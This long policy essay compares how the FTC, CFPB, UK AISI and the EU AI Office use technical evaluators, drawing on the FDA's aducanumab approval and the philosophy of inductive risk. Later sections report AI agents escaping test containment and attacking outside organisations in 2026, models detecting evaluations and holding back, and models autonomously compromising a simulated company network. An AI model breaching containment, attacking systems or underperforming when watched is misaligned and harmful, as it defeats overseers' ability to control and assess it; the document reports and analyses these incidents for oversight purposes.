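The FTC employed technical experts long before it had an Office of Technology. In 1940 it created a Medical Advisory Division to give opinions on advertisers' claims about foods, drugs and cosmetics, and by 1953 the division's successor was analysing and testing samples of products under investigation. A technologist who tests an AI detector does much the same job. Later units dealt with the internet and mobile phones, and the agency created the post of chief technologist in 2011.

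The Office of Technology, which followed in 2023, supports investigations and lawsuits, advises staff and commissioners on policy and research, and tracks new technology through contact with outside experts. When the FTC announced the office, it called enforcement the top priority. The agency planned to hire about 12 people, which would roughly double its number of technologists, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. That implies about two dozen technologists in an agency that had some 1,200 employees in 2025.

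The technical staff belong to one central team under the chief technologist, who sends them to work with the bureaus that run the cases. The staff report lists flexibility as one advantage, since a bureau may need a security engineer this year and an interface design specialist the next. A central team can also share methods and produce work in a consistent style. The office generally leaves big-data analysis, software development and computer support to other parts of the agency.

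In a 2023 inquiry into cloud computing, for example, the office's staff consulted lawyers from the bureaus of competition and consumer protection, chose the areas to examine and wrote a public request for information. They also organised a panel discussion with competition bureau staff. People from the different offices then analysed the comments together and identified themes such as the fees customers pay to move their data elsewhere. The technologists took part from the choice of questions onwards, although they reported to a different office from the lawyers.

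The CFPB's *Hiring technologists to protect consumers* describes a different structure, as it stood in 2024. The bureau placed technologists in Enforcement, which investigates suspected violations and brings cases, and in Supervision, which sends examiners into financial companies to check whether they are following the law. The technologists worked in project teams with lawyers and market specialists, and the bureau did not expect them to be experts in consumer finance law. They might analyse the algorithm a bank used to decide which products a customer could have.

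Each technologist reported to a senior technologist, who reported to the director of Enforcement or Supervision. The chief technologist advised the head of the bureau, led the programme and regularly brought all the technologists together to share unfinished work. Designers also met designers from other parts of the bureau, who reviewed their work.

FTC staff expected an embedded unit to give technologists steadier working relationships with lawyers and deeper knowledge of one subject. The central unit makes it easier to move technologists to where they are most needed. In practice the designs overlap, because the FTC's technologists also join case teams. They differ mainly in who manages the technologists and how long they stay with the same colleagues. The staff report recommends neither design to other agencies. It also describes a third, in which agencies with regional offices can put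 technologists in each one.

The FTC's Office of Technology has outlasted the administration that created it. Jake Denton, a former researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, replaced Stephanie Nguyen as its head in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Appoints Jake Denton as Chief Technology Officer* (2025). In spring 2026 the FTC's *Bureau Directors* page listed Ian Mason as acting chief, and the agency still described the office's work under the same three headings.

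The CFPB's programme probably does not survive in any useful form. Meyer said in October 2025 that the bureau still employed technologists after several rounds of dismissal and reinstatement, but that court records suggested they could not do work such as supervising big technology companies. By July 2026 Cohen and colleagues considered the whole bureau "essentially dismantled". The contrast is weak evidence about the merits of the two designs, because the Trump administration set out to shrink the entire CFPB, and a central office there might have fared no better.

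### An AI researcher's reasons for joining a government institute

AISI brings no cases, so its staff cannot join an enforcement team. They can still choose what to study based on policy needs. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes his job as "technical work motivated by policy", which aims to inform governments about AI risks and help society coordinate on reducing them.

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, joined in April 2024 after leading safety research teams at two AI companies. He thought AI safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Every technical approach to safety still had to pass important conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the unsolved problems for years. He expected good solutions given enough time. He thought most people at the AI companies meant well, but that the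 market pushed them to put speed before caution, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices. To do that, officials needed to know the risks and how uncertain the researchers were about them.

His other reason was that technical work close to policy was especially short of staff, above all senior researchers. All kinds of safety work lacked people, he wrote, but this work lacked them most. All but one of the people he consulted thought he would do more good at AISI than at a company. He was also uncomfortable that safety research at a company can speed up AI development as well as make it safer, though he thought the benefits often outweighed this drawback. He thought more safety researchers should follow him, but not all of them.

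Much of Irving's early work there was on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He studied how such arguments might work for models ranging from those too weak to do serious harm to those that might escape human control. He also advised on the institute's evaluations and on diplomacy, and went to the AI summit in Seoul with the British delegation. Before joining, he asked what he would do if other people were already running the evaluations. Someone asked him what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics that the government would not have got if it had hired him only to answer its questions.

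Irving wrote his essay partly to recruit others, and it explains why a researcher might want such a job better than it shows what the job achieves. The arrangement he describes is also looser than the one Meyer recommends, because a researcher can choose subjects with policy in mind and still let someone else draft the policy.

### Sharing the goal and keeping a distance

Irving liked the "sense of common goals" at AISI and among the officials he dealt with, where people disagreed mainly about strategy and details. A critic could see a risk in this, because if everyone agrees on the goal, nobody may ask whether the evidence for it is weak.

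The AI detector case illustrates the danger. The detector's accuracy depends heavily on which texts the tester feeds it. It might do well on unedited AI essays and badly on short passages that a person has reworked. Nguyen and colleagues advise lawyers to tell technologists their working theory of harm early, so the technologists can focus on the right questions. But a tester who has heard for months that the company is lying may pick harder texts without intending to cheat. The technologist may also have proposed the case, and would have to admit a mistake if the tool worked.

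The CFPB's current leaders make a related complaint about the bureau's past. In *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, deputy director Gradler (2026) wrote that examinations used to continue while staff looked for support for novel legal theories, and promised an end to "fishing expeditions". Gradler was arguing for large staff cuts, gave no examples and did not single out technologists. But an agency invites this kind of accusation when the people who gather the evidence also want the case to succeed.

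One answer is to have technologists report to someone outside the case team. At the FTC, technologists don't report to the lawyers who might dislike their test results, and they can move on to another bureau's case. The CFPB's technologists worked beside the same lawyers for longer, but a senior technologist managed them and colleagues from outside the team saw their work before it was finished, so someone who understood the method could object to a badly chosen set of texts.

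Neither agency seems to have designed its reporting lines to provide this protection. The CFPB said it had senior technologists report to division directors to signal the importance of technical expertise, and FTC staff wrote about flexibility and consistent work. The protection is also partial. The CFPB's senior technologists reported to someone outside the case team, but that person was the director whose division was bringing the case. FTC technologists report through a chief technology officer, who was replaced soon after the presidency changed hands. Technologists at both agencies have some protection from an impatient lawyer, but much less from an agency head who has already decided what the evidence should show.

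Courts provide another check, because the company can hire its own experts to challenge the agency's test. But as Cohen and colleagues point out, many agencies prefer settlement to litigation, so in many cases no judge hears the two sides' experts. The company may still dispute the test in private if it can afford to.

Cohen and colleagues propose a separate board to produce trial-ready forensic evidence, because agencies struggle to gather proof that would stand up in court. The board would also put some distance between the people who run the tests and those who want to win the case. The case team would still need its own technologist to know what to ask the board to test.

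## The case for giving AI evaluators regulatory duties

The FTC's technologists work for an agency that can take a company to court. AISI and CAISI have no such power, so a developer that gets a worrying test result can repair the model, delay it or release it anyway. Supporters of regulatory duties think a test protects the public only if somebody has to act on the result, so they would put government testers in a body that can give companies orders.

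Supporters' best American evidence comes from mid-2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and that its results had little influence on what happened. CAISI belongs to the department that formally made the decision, but nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

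The same article also weakens the argument, because it describes AISI as much more influential than CAISI, although neither has regulatory powers. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. A developer that wants to know about its model's flaws evidently doesn't need an order to cooperate with evaluators. Supporters of regulatory duties can answer that voluntary cooperation is least dependable when a flaw is expensive to fix or a rival is about to release a similar model. In an analysis summarised by The EU AI Act Newsletter, Farrell recommended combining British-style technical expertise with the EU's regulatory power.

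Another argument for this view is accountability. A regulator would shift part of a decision like the release of Astra from the company to officials whom a parliament can question and a court can overrule.

### How the evaluator's work changes

If the AI Office had run AISI's test of Astra on the simulated network, a break-in would not have shown that OpenAI had broken the law. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't forbid them to build models with such abilities. An evaluator with a regulatory duty would also have to find out whether OpenAI's own risk assessment had considered an attack like this one, whether the safeguards in the released version would have stopped it, and whether the company had described both accurately to the AI Office.

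The evidence also has to withstand attempts to discredit it. A research team can report a striking result with suitable caveats and improve the method later. If the result supports an order to withdraw a product, the company's lawyers will ask which version of the model the team tested, how many attempts it allowed and whether anyone else could repeat the test. The evaluator needs records to answer those questions and cannot casually change the method halfway through. An informal conversation with the company's engineers might be the quickest way to understand a strange result, but it may become part of a dispute.

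Evaluators at a regulator run their own tests and judge other people's. The AI Act and its code of practice give outside evaluators a part in assessing the most capable models, which raises the question of who is qualified. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed a scoring system for such evaluators with specialists from 19 organisations. The European Commission wants them to be free from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

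None of this requires the person who runs the test to decide what happens to the company. The EU's procedure shows how much legal weight a test can carry when someone else makes the decision.

### From an alert to a fine

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise the makers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Later articles assign some steps to the AI Office and others to the Commission, but under the definitions reproduced beside the Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*, any reference to the AI Office means the Commission.

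Much regulatory work happens before anyone uses a formal power. The European Commission says its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office talks to developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The Office has held these dialogues since 2025, a year before its enforcement powers began, and may use those powers when talking is not enough.

The Scientific Panel can start the formal process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of members to support it, so a full panel of 60 would need 31 votes. Article 68 forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone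 in their work for the panel. They can start preparing an alert at any time, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

The panel makes the technical judgment of whether the evidence points to a danger. The Commission decides what to do about it, after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, so an alert from the EU's own chosen experts does not oblige anyone to open an investigation.

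The next step is usually a request for information. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that developers must keep, along with anything else it needs to check whether they comply. Deciding what to ask for is technical work, much like the help that FTC technologists gave lawyers in discovery. The panel can also propose a request if a member in charge of one of its tasks has the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office then considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and may refuse it if the panel's plans for handling the data look insecure. The Commission issues the request, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer.

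If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a qualified alert. The office's evaluators, or outside experts appointed by the Commission, design the tests, run them and interpret the results. The Commission issues the decision that compels the company to give access to its model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires that decision to specify the technical means and the deadline. The access can be as deep as that of the developer's own employees, and the Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would let it watch the tests.

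Article 93 is the most direct link between a test and a legal consequence. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk. It can also request that a developer meet its other obligations, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that ignores a request. Evaluators can estimate how serious the danger is and check whether a proposed repair works. The Commission has to decide whether a measure is "necessary and appropriate", which for a widely used model means weighing the danger against what people would lose without the model. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

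The Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can do this on the basis of a prima facie finding, one that looks sound at first examination. An evaluator's early result could have its greatest effect at this stage, when the fewest people have checked it.

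Companies have procedural rights throughout. Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) shows that the AI Act borrows some of them from an older EU law on checking products. Under that law's *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before acting, it must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is too urgent. Evaluators supply the technical part of those grounds, and lawyers have to show how the facts amount to a breach.

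Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the company intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading information, ignored a requested measure or refused access to its model. Test results help establish what happened, but intent, negligence and the size of the fine are legal questions. The fine must reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

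Before deciding, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), each request for information or model access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

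### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers after AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, met the Scientific Panel in a special session on loss of control.

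Panel members contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, which could include cases that neither company had made public. The AI Office also asked whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security practices. On the Commission's account, the panel helped shape a request that the Commission could already make, which is a smaller role than issuing a qualified alert.

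KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. If so, the AI Office briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions at the November meeting, one day before the replies arrived.

By 5 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open them that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that staff were assessing the replies.

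Whether the AI Act applies to these incidents could matter more than the companies' answers. The Act exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's remark that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Evaluators can establish how an agent got out and which systems it reached, but they can't settle which reading of the Act is right.

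The table sets the regulator's evaluator beside the other two jobs, using the AI Office, AISI and CAISI, and a typical ministerial adviser.

| | Adviser | Evaluator at a non-regulatory body | Evaluator at a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | None against companies; sees what officials share | By agreement, which the company can end | By legal demand, with fines for refusal |
| Form of evidence | Briefing or estimate for one decision-maker | Research report on a test and its conditions | File that can support exact legal grounds and withstand a challenge |
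| Duty to hear the company | None | None in law, though an agreement may include one | Normally at least 10 working days before a measure and 21 days before a fine |
| Publication | Usually up to the official who asked | Institute may publish, within its agreements and its department's wishes | Limited by the case and by business secrets |
| Who can overrule | The official, simply by ignoring the advice | Department heads can stop the work; the company can disregard the result | Managers and the Commission, then the EU courts |
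| What a finding triggers | Nothing automatic | Possible voluntary repair or warning to ministers | Possible order to repair, restrict or withdraw a model, and possible fine |

The Scientific Panel is mostly an adviser, even though it serves a regulator. However, the Commission may appoint its members to carry out evaluations. A member whose evaluation work could compromise a panel task must hand that task to a colleague.

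### Drug reviewers and aducanumab

Medicine has a much older version of this arrangement. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The company runs the trials and hands over the data. FDA physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists each review their part of the application, often reanalysing the raw results, and recommend approval or refusal. Their supervisors write further memos, and a senior official signs the decision. The agency can also consult a committee of outside experts, whose public votes are not binding.

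The FDA has to rule on a drug application, and the drug stays off the market until the agency approves it, so the reviewers' work always leads to a decision. Supporters of regulatory duties want the same for AI tests. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company can release a model without permission, and the Commission must find grounds to intervene.

But a duty to decide does not ensure that the decision follows the reviewers' evidence, as the case of aducanumab shows. Biogen developed the drug to treat Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 the company stopped two large, nearly identical trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Biogen later analysed more data and reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.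 Many patients on the high dose also developed brain swelling.

The FDA's reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the results. The clinical side, led by Billy Dunn, head of the agency's neuroscience office, found the successful trial persuasive and thought the failure of the other could be explained. The statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, thought the evidence did not show that the drug worked, and the agency's head of biostatistics agreed. In November 2020 the outside committee considered whether the FDA could treat the successful trial as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

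On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, on a different basis. Its accelerated approval route lets the agency accept an indirect measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, provided the company confirms the benefit later. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, supported this route because aducanumab clearly removed amyloid. Biogen had until 2030 to complete a confirming trial. Three members of the outside committee resigned in protest. Congressional investigators later criticised the agency for working unusually closely with Biogen and failing to keep proper records of many of their contacts. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

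A defender of the decision could point out that patients with a fatal disease and few treatments may reasonably accept more uncertainty than a statistician would, and that weighing this was Cavazzoni's job. The agency also disclosed the disagreement, publishing Massie's dissent before the committee met and releasing the internal reviews after approval. But once the FDA had approved the drug, doctors could prescribe it whatever the statisticians thought. Regulatory duties let evaluators' findings inform a binding decision without giving evaluators the final say, and the agency's authority can then make a disputed judgement look like a scientific finding.

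FDA reviewers rely mainly on trials that the drug company designed and paid for, usually after long discussions with the agency. AI evaluators can run many tests themselves, which should make them less dependent on the developer's account, but they have no settled equivalent of the two successful trials that the FDA has traditionally expected.

### Proposals in Congress

American legislators have proposed several ways to give AI evaluators more authority, ranging from a firmer legal basis for CAISI to requiring approval before AI models are released. The most modest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California. It would write CAISI's existing tasks into law, making the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and give it $20 million a year. It would also commission a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST or gain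 more powers. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. A month later Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, which would make CAISI something closer to a regulator. CAISI would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. A frontier developer would have to hire a licensed auditor, but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. In mid-2026, Transformer reported that the sponsors had not introduced the bill. It had lost most Democrats' support because of a provision overriding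 state laws, and so had almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 survey by Transformer, covers three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, as the FDA does for new drugs. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. None of the three had become law by early December.

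Evaluators stationed inside a company would see how its staff use a model during development, which a test just before release might miss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s. It limits how long each inspector stays at one site, because someone who works alongside a company's staff for years may start to share their view of the risks. The Biogen case suggests that AI agencies would need similar limits, and careful records of meetings, even if their evaluators worked off-site.

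### Investigator, expert and judge

Suppose the AI Office suspects a company of breaking the rules, its own evaluators test the model, and the Commission then finds the company at fault and fines it. Critics would say that one institution has acted as investigator, expert witness and judge. Like technologists on an enforcement team, evaluators may feel pressure to support the case, and officials who authorised the investigation may not want to admit that it was a mistake. AISI avoids this problem because it has no enforcement case to support.

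American law has dealt with the same complaint for decades. In formal agency hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 bars employees who investigate or prosecute a case from advising on the decision, but it exempts the agency's heads. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a case about a Wisconsin medical board, the Supreme Court held that a body can investigate a matter and then judge it without automatically denying someone a fair hearing. A challenger would have to show actual bias or circumstances that made bias too likely.

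The EU relies more on outside checks than on dividing staff. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation, and must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer being evaluated can object if it thinks the experts lack the independence or competence that the Act requires. It can also answer the Commission's preliminary findings and use its own outside technical experts. If these experts agree to confidentiality, they can normally see the Commission's file without redactions, so they can look for flaws in a test that the company's own staff never see in full. The Court of Justice provides a further check from outside the process.

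These safeguards are strongest for fines, because only there can the court set its own figure. If a company challenges an order to withdraw a model, the court can annul the order but generally will not replace the Commission's judgement with its own, and judges tend to leave complex technical assessments to the regulator. Yet a withdrawal could cost a company more than a fine. Litigation also takes years, and by the time it ends, a newer model may have made the dispute commercially irrelevant.

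The rules on access to the file leave another gap because they exclude the internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel. If an AI Office evaluator wrote a memo arguing that a test was badly designed, the company's experts would probably never read it. The panel's published opinions may reveal some disagreement, but the AI Office's own evaluators have no equivalent way to make theirs public. Outsiders could judge the FDA's decision on aducanumab largely because the agency released Massie's dissent and the memos that rejected it. The Commission could do the same for evaluations that support an order, with trade secrets removed. A company could then see whether the people who ran the tests had agreed with the officials who relied on them.

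## Where a test result ends and a policy judgement begins

Publishing an evaluator's memo would help outsiders most if they could tell its findings from its policy judgements. Weinberg's trans-scientific questions make this difficult because no practical experiment can answer them. Another argument from the philosophy of science applies more broadly. It holds that even when an experiment works, nobody can accept the result without deciding how bad it would be to be wrong.

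### How sure is sure enough

The best-known version is Rudner's six-page essay *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A factory might check either claim on a sample, but anyone would want more evidence about the drug. That extra caution comes from the ethical view that a death is worse than a faulty buckle, so on Rudner's account scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, credits the philosopher Carl Hempel with the phrase "inductive risk" for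 the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

An AI evaluation with few attempts gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. According to gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, an earlier and easier AISI cyber range, in 2 of 10 attempts. The best estimate of its success rate is 20%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. A model with a true success rate of about 3% would complete the range two or more times in ten attempts only about one time in forty, and a model with a rate of about 56% would complete it two or fewer times just as rarely.

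A tester could truthfully write that GPT-5.5 usually fails, which might falsely reassure people, or that it may succeed more often than not, which might alarm them needlessly. Real attackers can also try again. At a 20% success rate, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one break-in, and even at the bottom of the interval the chance is 22%. Whether to report the rate for one attempt or for ten depends on the kind of attacker the tester has in mind.

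### Reporting the odds and leaving the choice

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, thought that Rudner had misdescribed the scientist's job. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Jeffrey pointed out that the seriousness of a mistake depends on how people use a hypothesis. On the same evidence, a batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children. Scientists cannot foresee every use, so they cannot weigh the consequences of every error. Jeffrey proposed that they assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, so that whoever has to act can combine the probability with the consequences of a mistake. He claimed only that Rudner's argument led to this position, not that the position was fully satisfactory.

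Defenders of separate testing institutes want much the same division of labour. Suppose evaluators tell a minister that a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and the minister must decide whether to release it. The right choice depends on how the harm from releasing a dangerous model compares with the harm from needlessly delaying a safe one.

| | Wrong release costs 9, needless delay costs 1 | Both cost 1 |
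|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of releasing | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Expected cost of withholding | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Probability of danger above which withholding is right | 10% | 50% |
| Choice at 30% | Withhold | Release |

The break-even probability is the cost of a needless delay divided by the sum of the two costs. Evaluators can work out the 30% without knowing the minister's view of the costs, and two ministers can accept the same 30% and decide differently without either misreading the science.

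Evaluators can rarely give a probability of danger, such as 30%, because a model's success rate on a cyber range does not measure that. To derive such a probability from the success rate, someone has to estimate who would misuse the model, how well their targets defend themselves and whether the safeguards would hold. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the best way to model such risks, and concluded that the technical questions about building a risk model cannot be cleanly separated from questions about who builds and checks it.

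Jeffrey knew that many statisticians of the time thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning any probability. One alternative was the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. When a wrong release is nine times as bad as a needless delay, the rule means withholding the model, however unlikely the danger. Jeffrey called it a counsel of "extreme conservatism or pessimism". An evaluator who adopted it on a minister's behalf would be making the minister's decision.

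Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He wrote that to report 30%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can reply that being 30% confident of something does not require accepting a further claim about one's confidence. In practice, an evaluator can also publish the raw count, so that readers can calculate whichever interval they want. The choice of interval matters. For 2 successes in 10 runs, a 95% interval includes the possibility that the model succeeds more often than not, but an 80% interval, which runs from about 5% to 45%, does not.

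A raw count already reflects judgements that testers made while producing it. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, developed this objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of the pollutant dioxin in rats. Pathologists had to decide which slides of rat liver showed tumours, and when other pathologists later read the same slides, they counted differently. Classing borderline slides as cancerous could make industry pay for needless controls, while classing them as harmless could leave people exposed. The official who receives the final figure usually doesn't know that it depends on this choice. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas noted that earlier philosophers had tried to keep the testing of ideas to reason and evidence alone, but could not exclude values completely.

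Douglas thought that values can affect how much evidence scientists demand, but are not themselves evidence. A tester who fears cyberattacks may ask for stronger proof that a model is harmless, but must not record a failed break-in as a success.

### What AISI chose when it tested Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be high, so the small sample hardly matters here. It is harder to judge how closely the test conditions, most of which AISI's staff had to choose, resemble conditions outside the test.

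AISI began by choosing which danger to test for. With help from the security company SpecterOps, it spent five months building the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model had to obtain the scrambled form of the password for the administrator account that controls the research systems. That goal suits a study of industrial espionage, but the test did not measure whether a model could stay hidden or do damage afterwards, or how much it could help a human attacker. A team more worried about criminals shutting down hospitals would have built a different test.

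The dangers that get tested therefore depend on who designs the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between setting the rules of an evaluation, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and supplying tasks or data under rules that others have set. It covers three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of it running the models. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. A regulator that does this relies on somebody else's view of which harms matter when it enforces rules.

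AISI also had to decide how hard to push the models. It switched off their cyber safeguards and gave them only the objective. Testers who fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm will remove every obstacle and keep trying, rather than test the product as customers get it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's view that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. A failure may therefore mean only that the testers stopped too early or that the model held back, and AISI accordingly described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

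Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network for intruders. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly with the software that simulated the machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 or later. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud services, real users or neglected old machines, any of which might have given an attacker another way in.

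A router misconfiguration that AISI's staff had not intended let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they began in what AISI called a position of "assumed compromise", although they had no login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, stressed the difference between breaking into an organisation's network and being given a starting point inside it. AISI could have repaired the router and repeated the test before publishing, but it published at once, disclosed the error and promised a new version with separate starting points outside and inside the network. It had to judge whether it was worse to delay a warning that organisations could act on or to risk exaggerating what the models can do from outside.

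A result also looks different depending on what it is compared with. AISI compared the Astra models with Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April had been the first model to complete The Last Ones. It has not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy, and it did not test human attackers. Some news coverage contrasted the model's five hours with the institute's five months, but as Thesis9 points out, that compares passing a test with building one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports a comparison with the institute's own forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run, and the median was about 15 hours.

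*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Two equally capable models could easily differ by that much in ten attempts each, so the higher success rate is only weak evidence of improvement. The newer version also solved a range that no earlier model had passed, which is better evidence.

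### From a solved network to a "Critical" rating

Officials often word a finding more boldly when they turn it into advice. AISI's summary in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is that the models could compromise "a more secure network without human help". Peter Haigh of the NCSC went further, though cautiously, writing that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, which AISI had not tested.

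Haigh also predicted that open-weight models, which anyone can download, would probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI had found them four to six months behind the leading models. AISI had cautioned that an earlier comparison of this kind did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps in ability. Haigh may well be right, but the forecast is his own inference from a measured gap, and a reader of the NCSC's advice could easily mistake it for an AISI finding.

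According to ITPro, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. Burnham drew on the institute's research when he told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The doubling time may make that principle more urgent, but no measurement could establish it, and a Prime Minister is the right person to assert it.

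The hardest step to classify is AISI's support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating. OpenAI first reported that it could not rule out that level. This put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, which makes sense for a company that thinks missing a danger is much worse than taking unneeded precautions. On 1 September 2026, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the company now believed the model met the threshold. Three months later, AISI announced that its results supported the rating because the models had carried out a novel attack on a hardened target, one of the two ways to qualify.

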